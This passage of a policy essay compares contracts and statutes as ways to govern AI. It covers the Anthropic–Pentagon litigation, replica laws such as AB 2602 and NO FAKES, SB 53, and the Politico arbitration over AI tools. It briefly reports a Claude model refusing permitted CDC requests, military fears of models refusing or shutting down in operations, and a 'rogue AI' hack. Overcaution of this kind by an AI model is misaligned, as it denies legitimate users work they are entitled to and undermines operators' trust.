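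Judge Lin found that the real motive was to punish Anthropic for criticising the government in public, which violates the First Amendment. The Pentagon said it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly. She did not believe this, partly because the bans had been in force for two years without anyone calling the company a risk. She also pointed out that officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, which they would be unlikely to do if they suspected the company of sabotage.

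The judge held that the government should have warned Anthropic and let it respond before cutting it off. She relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling issued nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". That ruling required notice and a chance to respond before the label became final, and she saw no good reason to give an American company less. The government admitted that no statute authorised the boycott. Anthropic lost only its argument that the president had exceeded his powers and its claims against some agencies that had taken no final action.

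The ruling was a large victory for Anthropic, but it did not oblige the Pentagon to accept either of the company's bans. Judge Lin said repeatedly that the military could choose its suppliers and lawfully end its contracts. Her ruling protects a supplier from punishment for refusing a clause and arguing about it in public, but a buyer who dislikes the supplier's limits can still buy a model without them.

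### The ruling for the Pentagon

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on section 4713 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Rao joined it. The fullest account of the court's reasoning on the statute is *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

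Anthropic argued that section 4713, like the older law, was about bad actors. The majority replied that the statute's verbs do not require a bad motive, and that what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". To "manipulate" a product can mean to control it skilfully, and to "deny" a use can mean to decline to allow it. On this reading, a supplier that controls what its product may do and declines to allow some uses can be a supply chain risk, however good its reasons.

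The majority also gave the Secretary more deference than Judge Lin had, because the question involved national security. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important military operations to fail.

This concern mixes contractual limits with refusals that come from a model's training. A contract clause does not make a model stop working, and nobody in the California case disputed that Anthropic was unable to shut Claude down. But training can make a model refuse requests. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to fix the problem. A general might reasonably fear a similar refusal in combat, but accepting an "all lawful uses" clause would not by itself prevent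 one.

On free speech, the majority decided that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused contract terms, not because of what the company said (*Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, law professors' blog at Reason, 2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic fell outside the statute, which Congress had aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception to subvert government systems. (The passages of her opinion that CCIA quotes show this, although the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports the opposite.) She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

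Her warning implies a problem for anyone who hopes that suppliers' contracts will restrain governments. The more serious a company is about enforcing its red lines, the better it fits the majority's definition of a risk, so a company that stated the same two bans but never intended to enforce them would be safer.

Much of the disagreement between the two courts, neither of which has to follow the other, comes from the different statutes they applied. One statute refers to an "adversary" trying to "subvert" a system, which is hard to apply to an American company that bargains openly. The other covers "any person", which certainly includes such a company, and uses "manipulate", a looser word than "subvert". A judge could agree with both courts on the statutes without contradicting herself. But the statutes do not explain the disagreement over speech. The courts considered the same posts and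 the same refusal, but one saw punishment for criticism and the other saw a response to a bargaining position.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), a blog report, quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when nothing suggests hostility. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Judge Lin's.

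Two writers for the legal publication Lawfare see some merit in the petition. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court had not yet decided whether to rehear this one when Morse wrote on 20 November.

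The government appealed the California preliminary injunction in April, and both sides then asked the appeals court there to wait for the D.C. Circuit. So far, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain under section 4713, but Judge Lin's judgment stops the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors.

### Civilian agencies

In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use, proposed the same idea for civilian procurement. Its draft clause for buying AI would give the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose".

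The draft goes further than the Pentagon's demand by also barring a system from refusing to produce an answer or analysis because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. The Pentagon's clause changes what the supplier can object to, but this one would also govern how the model behaves. A company that had trained its model to decline certain requests would have to retrain it, sell the government a separate version or give up the government's business.

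The vendor usually writes the standard form in AI contracts, but with a clause like this the customer does. The clause would also apply to agencies that deal with the public every day, such as tax and immigration offices. The Pentagon dispute was partly about possible battlefield uses, but these agencies are more likely to use a model to sort through records about people living in the United States.

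### Why some critics sided with neither

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, calls the practice behind this dispute "regulation by contract". Her objection applies to the Pentagon's clause as much as to Anthropic's bans. Officials negotiate procurement contracts to buy things, usually in private and with one supplier at a time. She doubts that such contracts are adequate for making decisions about surveillance and lethal force, which affect people who have no part in the negotiation. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, also argues that neither side's contract terms should settle these questions.

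The events of 2026 strongly support this view. Hegseth changed the terms for every military AI contract with one memorandum. OpenAI and the Pentagon revised their contract's wording on surveillance within days of public criticism, and the public saw only the parts of the contract that OpenAI chose to release. For a while, the rules on using a model to help surveil Americans depended on which company had made it.

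Anthropic's defenders can reply that Congress had not written the missing rules, so removing the company's limits would have let the Pentagon do whatever existing law allowed until Congress wrote them. That is a fair reason for a supplier to insist on its limits in the meantime, but it does not give the supplier the right to make the final decision.

The critics' argument is also stronger against the ban on domestic surveillance than against the ban on autonomous weapons. The company that built a model has good evidence about whether it can safely control a weapon, and a contract is a sensible place to record what the model is fit for. But whether the government may build profiles of its own citizens from data it has bought is a question about those citizens' rights, and knowing how Claude works gives Anthropic no special authority to answer it.

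## The case for statutes that govern contracts

Some critics wanted legislators, rather than Anthropic or the Pentagon, to decide how the military may use AI. A statute can do this without replacing contracts, by setting the conditions a contract must meet and leaving the parties to agree on the price and the details. Supporters of this approach think contract and statute work better together than either does alone.

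The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, acts as if it agrees. Its members ratified their film agreement in December 2023, and by April 2024 the union was co-sponsoring a California bill on the same subject. In a guide, the union told members that AI rules would come from "a variety of sources and not just collective bargaining agreements". One reason is that the union's agreement may not bind whoever buys an actor's replica from a bankrupt studio. According to the guide, publicity laws and new legislation the union was pursuing would help in that case.

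Some of these laws cancel unfair clauses, and some create a right that people can license. Others require a company to include certain terms in its licences, or hold it to its published safety promises.

### Cancelling unfair clauses

AB 2602, which SAG-AFTRA co-sponsored, was a response to contracts that let a company use a performer's simulated voice and likeness "throughout the universe and in perpetuity". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives that example in *AB 2602* (2024), its analysis of the bill for legislators. The committee thought non-union performers were especially at risk because they may have no agent to negotiate for them.

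AB 2602, now California's *Labor Code section 927*, makes a replica clause in a contract for someone's services unenforceable only if three conditions are met. First, the clause lets the company use a replica in place of work the person would otherwise have done in person. Second, it lacks a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. Third, the person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica terms nor a union whose agreement expressly covers replicas. Having a lawyer counts only if the contract states the terms clearly and the person signed or initialled it.

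Suppose Ruth Pell, the invented actor, takes a non-union job in a bank's advert without hiring a lawyer. Her contract lets the bank use her replica in "any future promotion". The bank films her for one day, then uses the replica in twelve more adverts, which she would otherwise have acted in herself. The clause has all three features, so the bank cannot rely on it.

A small change to the facts would make the clause enforceable. If it had described the twelve adverts, it would bind Ruth even though nobody advised her. It would also bind her, however vague it was, if a lawyer had negotiated it and the contract stated it clearly. The committee's analysis wrongly warns that even specific clauses would fail without a lawyer or a union. California's rule makes some sense, since a lawyer can object to a vague clause, and with a specific one Ruth at least knows what she is selling. But the rule also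 upholds a specific clause that pays her almost nothing.

The rest of the contract also remains in force. If Ruth promised not to advertise for other banks, the law does not affect that exclusivity clause, and she could lose work because of it even when the replica clause is unenforceable.

Section 927 also gives her no new claim for damages. It takes away the bank's permission, but she still needs another law that makes it illegal to use her replica without permission. The older right of publicity usually covers adverts but often not dramas.

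New York's counterpart, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025), follows the same pattern. It took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the law firm Littler's *New York's Digital Replica Law and its Impact on Artificial Intelligence*. California's law applies to new performances from the same date. New York defines a replica more narrowly, as one so close to the real person that a layperson could not readily tell them apart. California requires only that it be "highly realistic" and readily identifiable as the person, so a replica of Ruth that looked slightly artificial might count there but not in New York.

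Laws that cancel contract clauses face a constitutional objection, because both the US and California constitutions restrict laws that substantially impair contracts. If a court finds the impairment substantial, the state must show that the law has a significant and legitimate public purpose and that its changes to the parties' rights are reasonable and suited to that purpose. The committee expected AB 2602 to pass this test. The law leaves most of each contract intact, and a performer who signed a standard clause years ago could hardly have expected the clause to put her out of work.

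### How a union clause became law

The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, complained that AB 2602 was an attempt to "legislate a subject of collective bargaining" and override the deal the studios had just made. The committee met many of the association's requests by borrowing from that deal. An earlier draft had required a clause to "clearly define and detail all of the proposed uses" of a replica. The committee replaced those words with "reasonably specific description", the phrase the union and the studios had agreed on in 2023.

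The law firm Proskauer also reports in *California Enacts Generative AI Law Addressing Digital Replicas of Performers* that the strike settlement influenced the law. New York's statute and the federal NO FAKES bill use the same phrase.

This history supports the argument that negotiators can work out rules for legislators to extend to everyone else. But the wording the legislators copied was weaker than the wording it replaced. The union had accepted "reasonably specific" as part of a larger bargain that also gave its members minimum pay and an arbitrator to hear their complaints. Non-union performers in California are covered by the same phrase without those other protections.

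New York borrowed from the actors' contract again in December 2025, with a law requiring advertisers to disclose conspicuously to the public when an advert includes a "synthetic performer". The statute's definition of the term, quoted by the legal blog Byte Back (2026), resembles the union's 2023 definition. The contract required producers to notify the union, rather than the public, about such characters.

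Law also affects bargaining. SAG-AFTRA told members that a dead actor's representative should sign up to a state registry of publicity rights, such as California's, so that studios can find them. It also said it could raise AI training with the studios again if the courts and the Copyright Office decide that training requires consent.

AB 2602 gives employers a reason to sign union agreements too, because it does not void a clause if a union represents the performer and the union's agreement expressly covers replicas. But the law sets no standard for the union's terms, so a weak agreement protects the employer as well as a strong one.

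### Creating a right to license

Byte Back counted eight states that had passed laws specifically about AI replicas by August 2026: Tennessee, California, Illinois, New York, Utah, Arkansas, Montana and Washington. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 is unusual because it applies to the makers of the tools. A person can sue anyone who distributes software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable individual's voice or likeness without consent. A start-up selling an app that imitates only Ruth would therefore need a licence from her. A voice generator that can imitate anyone probably falls outside this rule, since imitating Ruth is not its main purpose.

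California's AB 1836, also from 2024, expanded the state's prohibitions on replicas of a deceased personality, according to a briefing by the law firm Perkins Coie. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised the bill that April as allowing heirs to sue over an unauthorised replica in an audiovisual work or a sound recording. But the bill protected only people whose likeness had commercial value when they died, which might exclude a little-known actor like Ruth.

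The NO FAKES bill would create a federal right for everyone, famous or not. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved, *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), makes it a property right that a living person can license but not sell. A bankruptcy court could not transfer it to her creditors. The bill also controls the form of the licence.

| Whose replica | Longest licence | Who signs | Other conditions |
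| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A living adult | 10 years | The adult personally | Reasonably specific description of the uses |
| A child | 5 years, ending at 18 | The child or a representative | The same description, and a court's approval |
| Someone who has died | No fixed limit while the right lasts | The owner of the right or a representative | The same description |
| A performer whose licence comes under a union agreement on replicas | Whatever the agreement allows | Whatever the agreement requires | Whatever the agreement requires |

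The right would last at least ten years after a person's death. Heirs could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they could show recent authorised public use of the person's voice or likeness.

Such a right could change the price of a licence considerably. A company would owe $25,000 for each work containing an unauthorised replica, and an individual $5,000, according to the law firm CMS (2026). If the bank made twelve adverts with Ruth's replica without asking her, it could owe $300,000. Even if she had only a one-in-ten chance of winning a lawsuit, the bank's expected cost would be $30,000, six times the $5,000 she charges banks.

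Congress has not yet passed the bill. Its sponsors have produced four versions in about three years, counting a 2023 discussion draft, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The committee approved the latest version unanimously on 18 June 2026, as its sponsors announced in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). On 30 September Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

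### Can people sign away too much?

A law that lets people license their identity also lets them agree to bad terms. The legal scholar Jennifer Rothman has raised this objection since the earliest drafts. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?* quotes her as writing "No one should own another person" about two drafts that she thought would let a company control a person's voice and likeness forever.

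The ban on outright sale addresses part of this problem. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in *The NO FAKES Act Needs Changes to Protect Video Games* (2026) that the ban keeps performers in control and protects them from coercion.

Rothman welcomes the ban but thinks a long, broad licence can do much the same damage. One reason, given in The Regulatory Review's *Reintroduced No FAKES Act Still Needs Revision* (2025), which is about the 2025 bill, is that the ten-year limit is weaker than it looks. Both the 2025 and 2026 bills let a company keep using replicas it made during the licence, in ways the licence allowed. The bank could make a hundred adverts with Ruth's replica in the last month of the tenth year and keep showing them. Some rule like this makes sense, because nobody would finance a film that had to leave cinemas and streaming services when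 an actor's licence ran out. Adverts have a much shorter life, so the bill could reasonably treat them differently.

Rothman also doubts that "reasonably specific" would restrict licences enough. She fears that a court might accept "in audio-visual works" as specific. A licence that broad could cover pornography. If it were also exclusive, Ruth would still own her right but could do almost nothing with it for ten years. The think tank's reply does not address this, because the ban on sale does not limit how broad a licence can be.

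The sponsors have since fixed one of the problems Rothman found. The 2025 bill let an "authorized representative" license a living adult's replica, possibly without the adult's knowledge. She considered this especially dangerous for young athletes, models and actors who had signed overreaching management deals. The 2026 committee version requires adults to sign for themselves, although a representative can still sign for a child if a court approves.

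She has also suggested requiring a lawyer for every licence. That would protect people who click "accept" on a website, but it would end many small deals. Ruth's museum pays her $300 for an audio guide, which is probably less than a lawyer would charge to read the contract. The other proposal seems better. It would require the licence to describe each use or, where that is impossible, to require the person's further consent later. Narrativ's advertisers already need a performer's approval for each script.

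She objects to the rules on the dead partly because the right would count as part of a dead person's taxable estate, so some heirs might have to sell replicas to pay the tax. The bill also rewards heirs for commercial use, since they lose the right after ten years if they don't use it. The 2026 version counts the continued sale of old films and recordings as use, which eases this pressure for the families of film actors and singers but not for the families of people who never made films or recordings.

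Even so, an actor without a federal right may be no safer. In a state with no replica law, a company can ask her to sign a permanent licence for any purpose, or copy her voice without asking. Rothman's criticisms are mostly reasons to tighten the bill's licensing rules, which the sponsors have shown they can do.

### Telling companies what to put in their licences

California's AI Transparency Act makes developers require their licensees to keep the hidden marks on AI-generated content. In 2025 legislators postponed its start from January to August 2026.

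Legislators have a practical reason to work through the licence. If a photo app pays to build an image generator into its product, the state may not know which model the app uses, but the model's developer does, because it signed the contract.

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, suggested that an agency could review and approve a model's licence before the developer releases the weights. Henderson and Lemley quote the suggestion as an example of policymakers' faith in licence terms. Approval would let the public's representatives help write the licence, but it would not stop people from sharing copies of the weights with the licence removed.

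### Holding companies to their published promises

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Large developers had already published voluntary policies on how they would test such models and handle serious risks. A member of the public who relied on one of these policies had no contract with the developer and usually could not sue if the developer ignored it.

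SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, turns this kind of policy into a legal duty. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and then follow it. A company whose framework promises to test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons would break the law by skipping the test. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

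The law resembles a contract in that the company writes most of the terms. Developers can therefore use different safety methods, and legislators do not have to choose between techniques that may be out of date in a year. But a company can also promise little. A developer that materially weakens its framework must publish and justify the change, which may be embarrassing but does not stop it from making the change. The maximum penalty is also small. At $1 million, it is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for developers subject to the law's strictest duties, which apply only above $500 million in revenue.

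In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called its approach "trust, but verify," a phrase he borrowed from an expert group that Newsom had convened. The first version relied more on trust than on verification. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened it and that it lost provisions on safety and liability. In 2026 California added what the governor's office describes as the first US standards for independent AI audits, according to *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (CBS News, 2026). Outside auditors could be a real improvement, because without them the main evidence on whether a company kept its promise comes from the company itself.

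New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety plans, but it gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, where SB 53 generally allows 15 days. Illinois has since passed a law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's experience matters most for now because its law took effect first. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how the state implements SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

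Congress has passed no equivalent. As of 4 December 2026, its members had made three major proposals, which the news site Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
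| --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability when a model's unintended actions harm third parties |

These proposals go beyond holding companies to promises they chose to make. Under the MONITOR Act, for example, the government could refuse to let a company release a model even if the company had followed its own framework exactly. Each would need President Trump's signature, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

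### Do statutes fix the rules too early?

Defenders of contracts object that legislators have to guess how a technology will develop, and that a wrong guess is hard to correct. SB 53, which Newsom signed after vetoing the broader SB 1047, gave them an example within its first year. In 2026 it turned out not to cover a hack involving OpenAI that the news site Mission Local counts among the first by rogue AI. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener, who wrote both bills, considers this a mistake.

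But SB 53 was less than a year old at the time, so its age is a poor explanation for the gap. Legislators had deliberately passed a narrow law after a veto and heavy lobbying. Legislation is vulnerable to such pressure, but so are contracts, and this weakness is different from fixing the rules too early.

A short statute that describes the result it is meant to prevent can stay current longer than a detailed contract that describes a technique. The actors' 2023 agreement defined one kind of replica by how producers made it, and that definition was out of date within three years. AB 2602 has avoided this problem because it defines a replica by how it looks and sounds, however the company made it.

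Legislators can also leave room for revision. NO FAKES would exempt licences under union agreements from its limits on length and wording, so the union and the studios could keep renegotiating their agreements every few years. The sponsors have also revised the bill repeatedly. The June 2026 committee version, for instance, added an exclusion for material that players generate inside video games, shortly after ITIF called for changes to protect games.

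The bill will be harder to revise once it passes, and the objection is most convincing when applied to the bill's effect on state law. NO FAKES would generally override state replica laws that did not exist on 2 January 2025, apart from those on sexual or election-related replicas. Section 927 would probably survive, since it was in force one day before the cut-off. A state that noticed a new abuse in 2028 might be unable to act on it. In the Regulatory Review article, Rothman says it is unclear what would happen to an older state law that legislators amend after the cut-off. She also points out that the rule would favour states such as Tennessee and California, which legislated quickly, over those that waited to see how the technology developed.

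## Can the terms be enforced?

SB 53 lets California's attorney general take a developer to court for breaking its published promises. Under a private contract, one of the parties has to enforce the terms. Supporters of union agreements think a well-organised union can do this, and supporters of licensing rely on the person whose voice or face a company has used to do it. Critics of use policies are more doubtful about enforcement, partly because Henderson and Lemley knew of no AI developer that had sued over its use restrictions.

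To enforce a contract, someone has to notice the breach, have a legal right to challenge it, win before a court or arbitrator, and get a remedy that leaves the violator worse off than if it had complied. Few AI disputes have got that far, but one at Politico, the American political news organisation, did.

### Politico's AI tools

The PEN Guild, part of the national union NewsGuild, represents journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News. It reached its first contract with the company in 2024. NewsGuild's *POLITICO and E&E News staffers ink first contract* describes a three-year deal that took 20 months to negotiate and included some of the news industry's first terms on AI.

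According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), those terms require Politico to give the union 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. They also require Politico to follow its own ethical standards and have a human oversee the work if it uses AI in newsgathering.

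In August 2024 Politico published AI-generated live summaries of the Democratic National Convention near the top of its home page without an editor checking them first. One used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide forbids, according to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025). The union also complained that the company removed errors instead of publishing corrections. The union filed its first grievance, a formal complaint under the contract, that month. Politico published AI-generated live summaries again for the vice-presidential debate in October.

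A second product, Report Builder, went live in March 2025. Politico developed it with the company CapitolAI for subscribers to its premium policy service. A subscriber could ask about a topic and receive a report of about 500 words, with a headline and citations to the work of named journalists. No editor read the report before the subscriber received it.

Politico staff tested the AI tool by asking what the Basket Weavers Guild and the League of Left-Handed Plumbers, neither of which exists, were lobbying Congress about. According to Tani (2025), in *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*, the resulting report described the weavers as worried about data privacy and the plumbers as supporting a tax break on tips. An earlier report treated *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, as still in force, although Politico had broken the news in 2022 that the court was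 about to overturn it.

The union took both complaints to an arbitration hearing on 11 July 2025. Joe Schatz, Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, argued that Report Builder was "outside the newsroom". Product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff did not review its output, so he argued that the newsroom's standards did not apply. Roush (2025), in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*, also quotes him admitting that he would not publish some of its reports as articles.

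Management had said that the tool replaced no journalists and worked more like a search engine for stories Politico had already published, and it told subscribers that the product was still in testing. This defence had some merit, because a newspaper doesn't normally need its union's permission to improve its search engine.

But if Schatz was right, an employer could avoid an AI clause by giving the project to its engineers. The contract's wording also seems to contradict him. MediaPost's *AI Fail* prints the newsgathering passage in full, although it describes the passage as company policy. The passage applies to AI "used by Politico or its employees", regardless of which department built it, and gives the "collection, organization, recording or maintenance of information" as examples of newsgathering.

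The arbitrator ruled for the union on both products on 26 November 2025. He found that Politico had given neither the notice nor the chance to bargain that the contract required, and that it had published without human oversight. A syndicated report by TokenRing (2025) quotes him as finding it "difficult to imagine a more literal example of newsgathering" than capturing a live feed to summarise and publish it. He also called some of Report Builder's output "erroneous and even absurd", according to Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*.

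Part of the ruling may become outdated. The arbitrator wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output", but a later tool might make far fewer mistakes. The duty to give notice and bargain would still cover an accurate tool if it changed journalists' jobs enough.

Politico's chief executive and its global editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision, in a statement reproduced in Ponsford's *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (2025). Politico and the union then spent months negotiating what the company should do. Politico agreed to close Report Builder and not to bring back the live summaries, the union announced in *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (NewsGuild, 2026). In a NewsGuild newsletter sent the same day, *AI fight explodes + Guild job opening*, the union's president called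 the case one of the first AI arbitrations in the American labour movement.

| Date | What happened | Months since the first grievance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | AI summaries of the convention, and the first grievance | 0 |
| March 2025 | Report Builder goes live | 7 |
| 11 July 2025 | Arbitration hearing | 11 |
| 26 November 2025 | Award | 15 |
| Late spring 2026 | Agreement to shut down both products | About 21 |

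The union won everything it asked for on the two products, but the process took more than half the term of a three-year contract. Report Builder was apparently available for over a year, including several months after the arbitrator ruled against it. An ordinary lawsuit could easily have taken as long. SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator expects notice, bargaining and arbitration over a synthetic performer to take about a month in total under the actors' 2026 agreement. That looks ambitious, since the arbitrator in the Politico case took four and a half months after the hearing to issue his award.

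### Noticing the breach

Politico's journalists could see the summaries on their home page and type questions into Report Builder. Similarly, if an actor is recognisable and somebody she knows watches the film, she can find out that a studio used her replica without asking, but an extra whose replica appears in a stadium crowd may never find out.

Breaches that don't appear on screen are harder to catch. Studios must now restrict access to replicas, but Ruth Pell, the hypothetical actor, has no way of knowing who opened her file last week. She also couldn't tell from a finished model whether a company had trained it on her old scenes.

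Some contracts make breaches easier to detect by requiring the company to reveal what it is doing. Ethovox, for example, lets the actors' union inspect its books. NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI* describes a clause at the publisher Ziff Davis that requires a label on AI-generated content in any publication that carries union members' bylines. Leaving off the label is itself a breach, but someone still has to suspect that AI produced the unlabelled article.

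### Who can complain

The PEN Guild could bring its case because it was a party to the contract. Most American journalists have no union to do this for them. About one in six journalists working for a US news outlet belonged to a union in 2022, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited by the Columbia Journalism Review.

A union can complain about a loss that no individual could easily take to court. In May 2025 the video game Fortnite introduced a Darth Vader who talked with players in an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones, who died in 2024, had given permission for AI to recreate his voice, but Fortnite used the replica instead of hiring one of the actors who had been earning money by imitating Vader in video games. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, said it supported the right of members and their estates to license replicas, but also had to protect its right to bargain when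 a replica replaced its members' work.

On 19 May the union filed an unfair labour practice charge, a formal accusation that an employer has broken labour law, against Llama Productions. Llama, a subsidiary of Fortnite's owner, Epic Games, had signed a union agreement. According to Newsday, the union accused Llama of changing the terms of employment without notice and refusing to bargain in good faith. The law firm Proskauer saw the dispute as more about process than the technology.

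The union took this complaint to the NLRB because the duty to bargain comes from a statute. A performer who licenses her voice on her own has no equivalent agency to complain to if the buyer exceeds the licence. The NLRB may not be much help, though, because the Columbia Journalism Review reports that it was already short of money and staff when President Trump began his shake-ups there.

The NLRB does not seem to have ruled on the Vader charge. Gaming Amigos (2025), a games website, reported that the union withdrew it, but relied on social media posts from 31 July and found no official statement. Three weeks earlier, the union had announced that 95 percent of voting members approved a new video game agreement, which ended a strike of nearly a year, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2025). Gaming Amigos suspects that the two events were connected, which is plausible because a union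 that has just agreed new terms has less reason to fight over conduct under the old ones.

If so, the charge may have given the union something to trade in negotiations, but it produced no public ruling on whether a game company must bargain before using a licensed AI voice in place of human imitators. It also didn't deter Epic from using the technology. In April 2026, the company announced a feature that lets people who build their own Fortnite worlds add AI characters that talk with players, according to Carcasole in *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*.

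### Winning the case

A union's chance of winning depends heavily on the terms the employer agreed to. NewsGuild members now have AI terms in more than three dozen contracts, and some would be much easier to enforce than others. At *The New Republic*, staff may use generative AI as a complementary tool in editorial work but not "as a primary tool for creation". An arbitrator could apply that to an article without much difficulty. By contrast, technology workers at *The New York Times* won a committee that must meet twice a year, if the union asks, to discuss AI's possible effects. The company can comply with that clause just by attending the meetings.

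The actors' terms fall in between, and there is little evidence of how enforceable they would be in a contested case. No arbitration award under the 2023 replica terms appears to be public, although they governed film and television work for more than two and a half years.

Actors still have no published ruling on how much detail a "reasonably specific description" must contain, so SAG-AFTRA cannot yet cite an arbitrator who has read the phrase as strictly as the union predicted. Studios may have followed the rules, or settled complaints before an arbitrator decided them. The parties may also have kept awards private, or breaches may have gone unnoticed.

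A clear clause can change what an employer does before anyone files a grievance, and the newspaper chain McClatchy provides good evidence of this. It has an AI tool that rewrites its reporters' stories, and many reporters don't want their names on the results. A McClatchy executive said the company would use a reporter's byline on AI-generated content where a union contract does not prohibit it, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Reporters at McClatchy papers without such a clause have had to refuse their bylines and hope that the company backs down.

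AI suppliers have less to rely on. If a developer sued over a model licence, copyright law might override the terms. Anthropic's case against the Pentagon in California did not directly test a use restriction, because the July hearing was about whether the government had punished the company for protected speech (Parloff, 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*).

### How large a penalty has to be

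Suppose a studio can save $200,000 by giving a human role to a Synthetic, an AI-generated character, that does not meet the 2026 agreement's test of "significant additional value". Suppose also that there is a 30 percent chance that the union catches the studio and makes it pay. (All these figures are invented.) The studio's expected penalty is 30 percent of the award, so the breach loses money on average only if the award is more than $200,000 divided by 0.3, or about $667,000.

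Suppose the human actor would have earned $60,000, and the rest of the $200,000 saving comes from a shorter shoot and a smaller crew. If an arbitrator could award only the actor's lost pay, the expected penalty would be 30 percent of $60,000, or $18,000, and the studio would come out $182,000 ahead on average. Even if the union caught every violation, the studio would still come out $140,000 ahead.

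The 30 percent depends on every earlier stage of enforcement. For instance, the union might notice 60 percent of breaches, pursue three-quarters of those and win two-thirds of the cases it pursues. If a labelling rule helped the union notice 90 percent of breaches, its overall chance of making the studio pay would rise to 45 percent, and a much smaller award would be enough.

| Chance that the studio has to pay | Award needed to cancel a $200,000 saving |
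| --- | --- |
| 100% | $200,000 |
| 45% | About $444,000 |
| 30% | About $667,000 |
| 10% | $2,000,000 |

Under the 2026 agreement, if a producer breaks its commitments on Synthetics, the union can seek damages that "will not necessarily be limited to" what a human performer would have earned, according to the Association of Talent Agents' summary. Under that wording, an arbitrator could at least consider awarding $667,000 for a $60,000 role.

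The clause does not guarantee such an award. The summary mentions no minimum or multiplier, and arbitrators usually try to compensate the injured side rather than punish the other. The union would probably have to show that the breach cost its members more than one actor's pay, perhaps by arguing that other producers had copied the studio.

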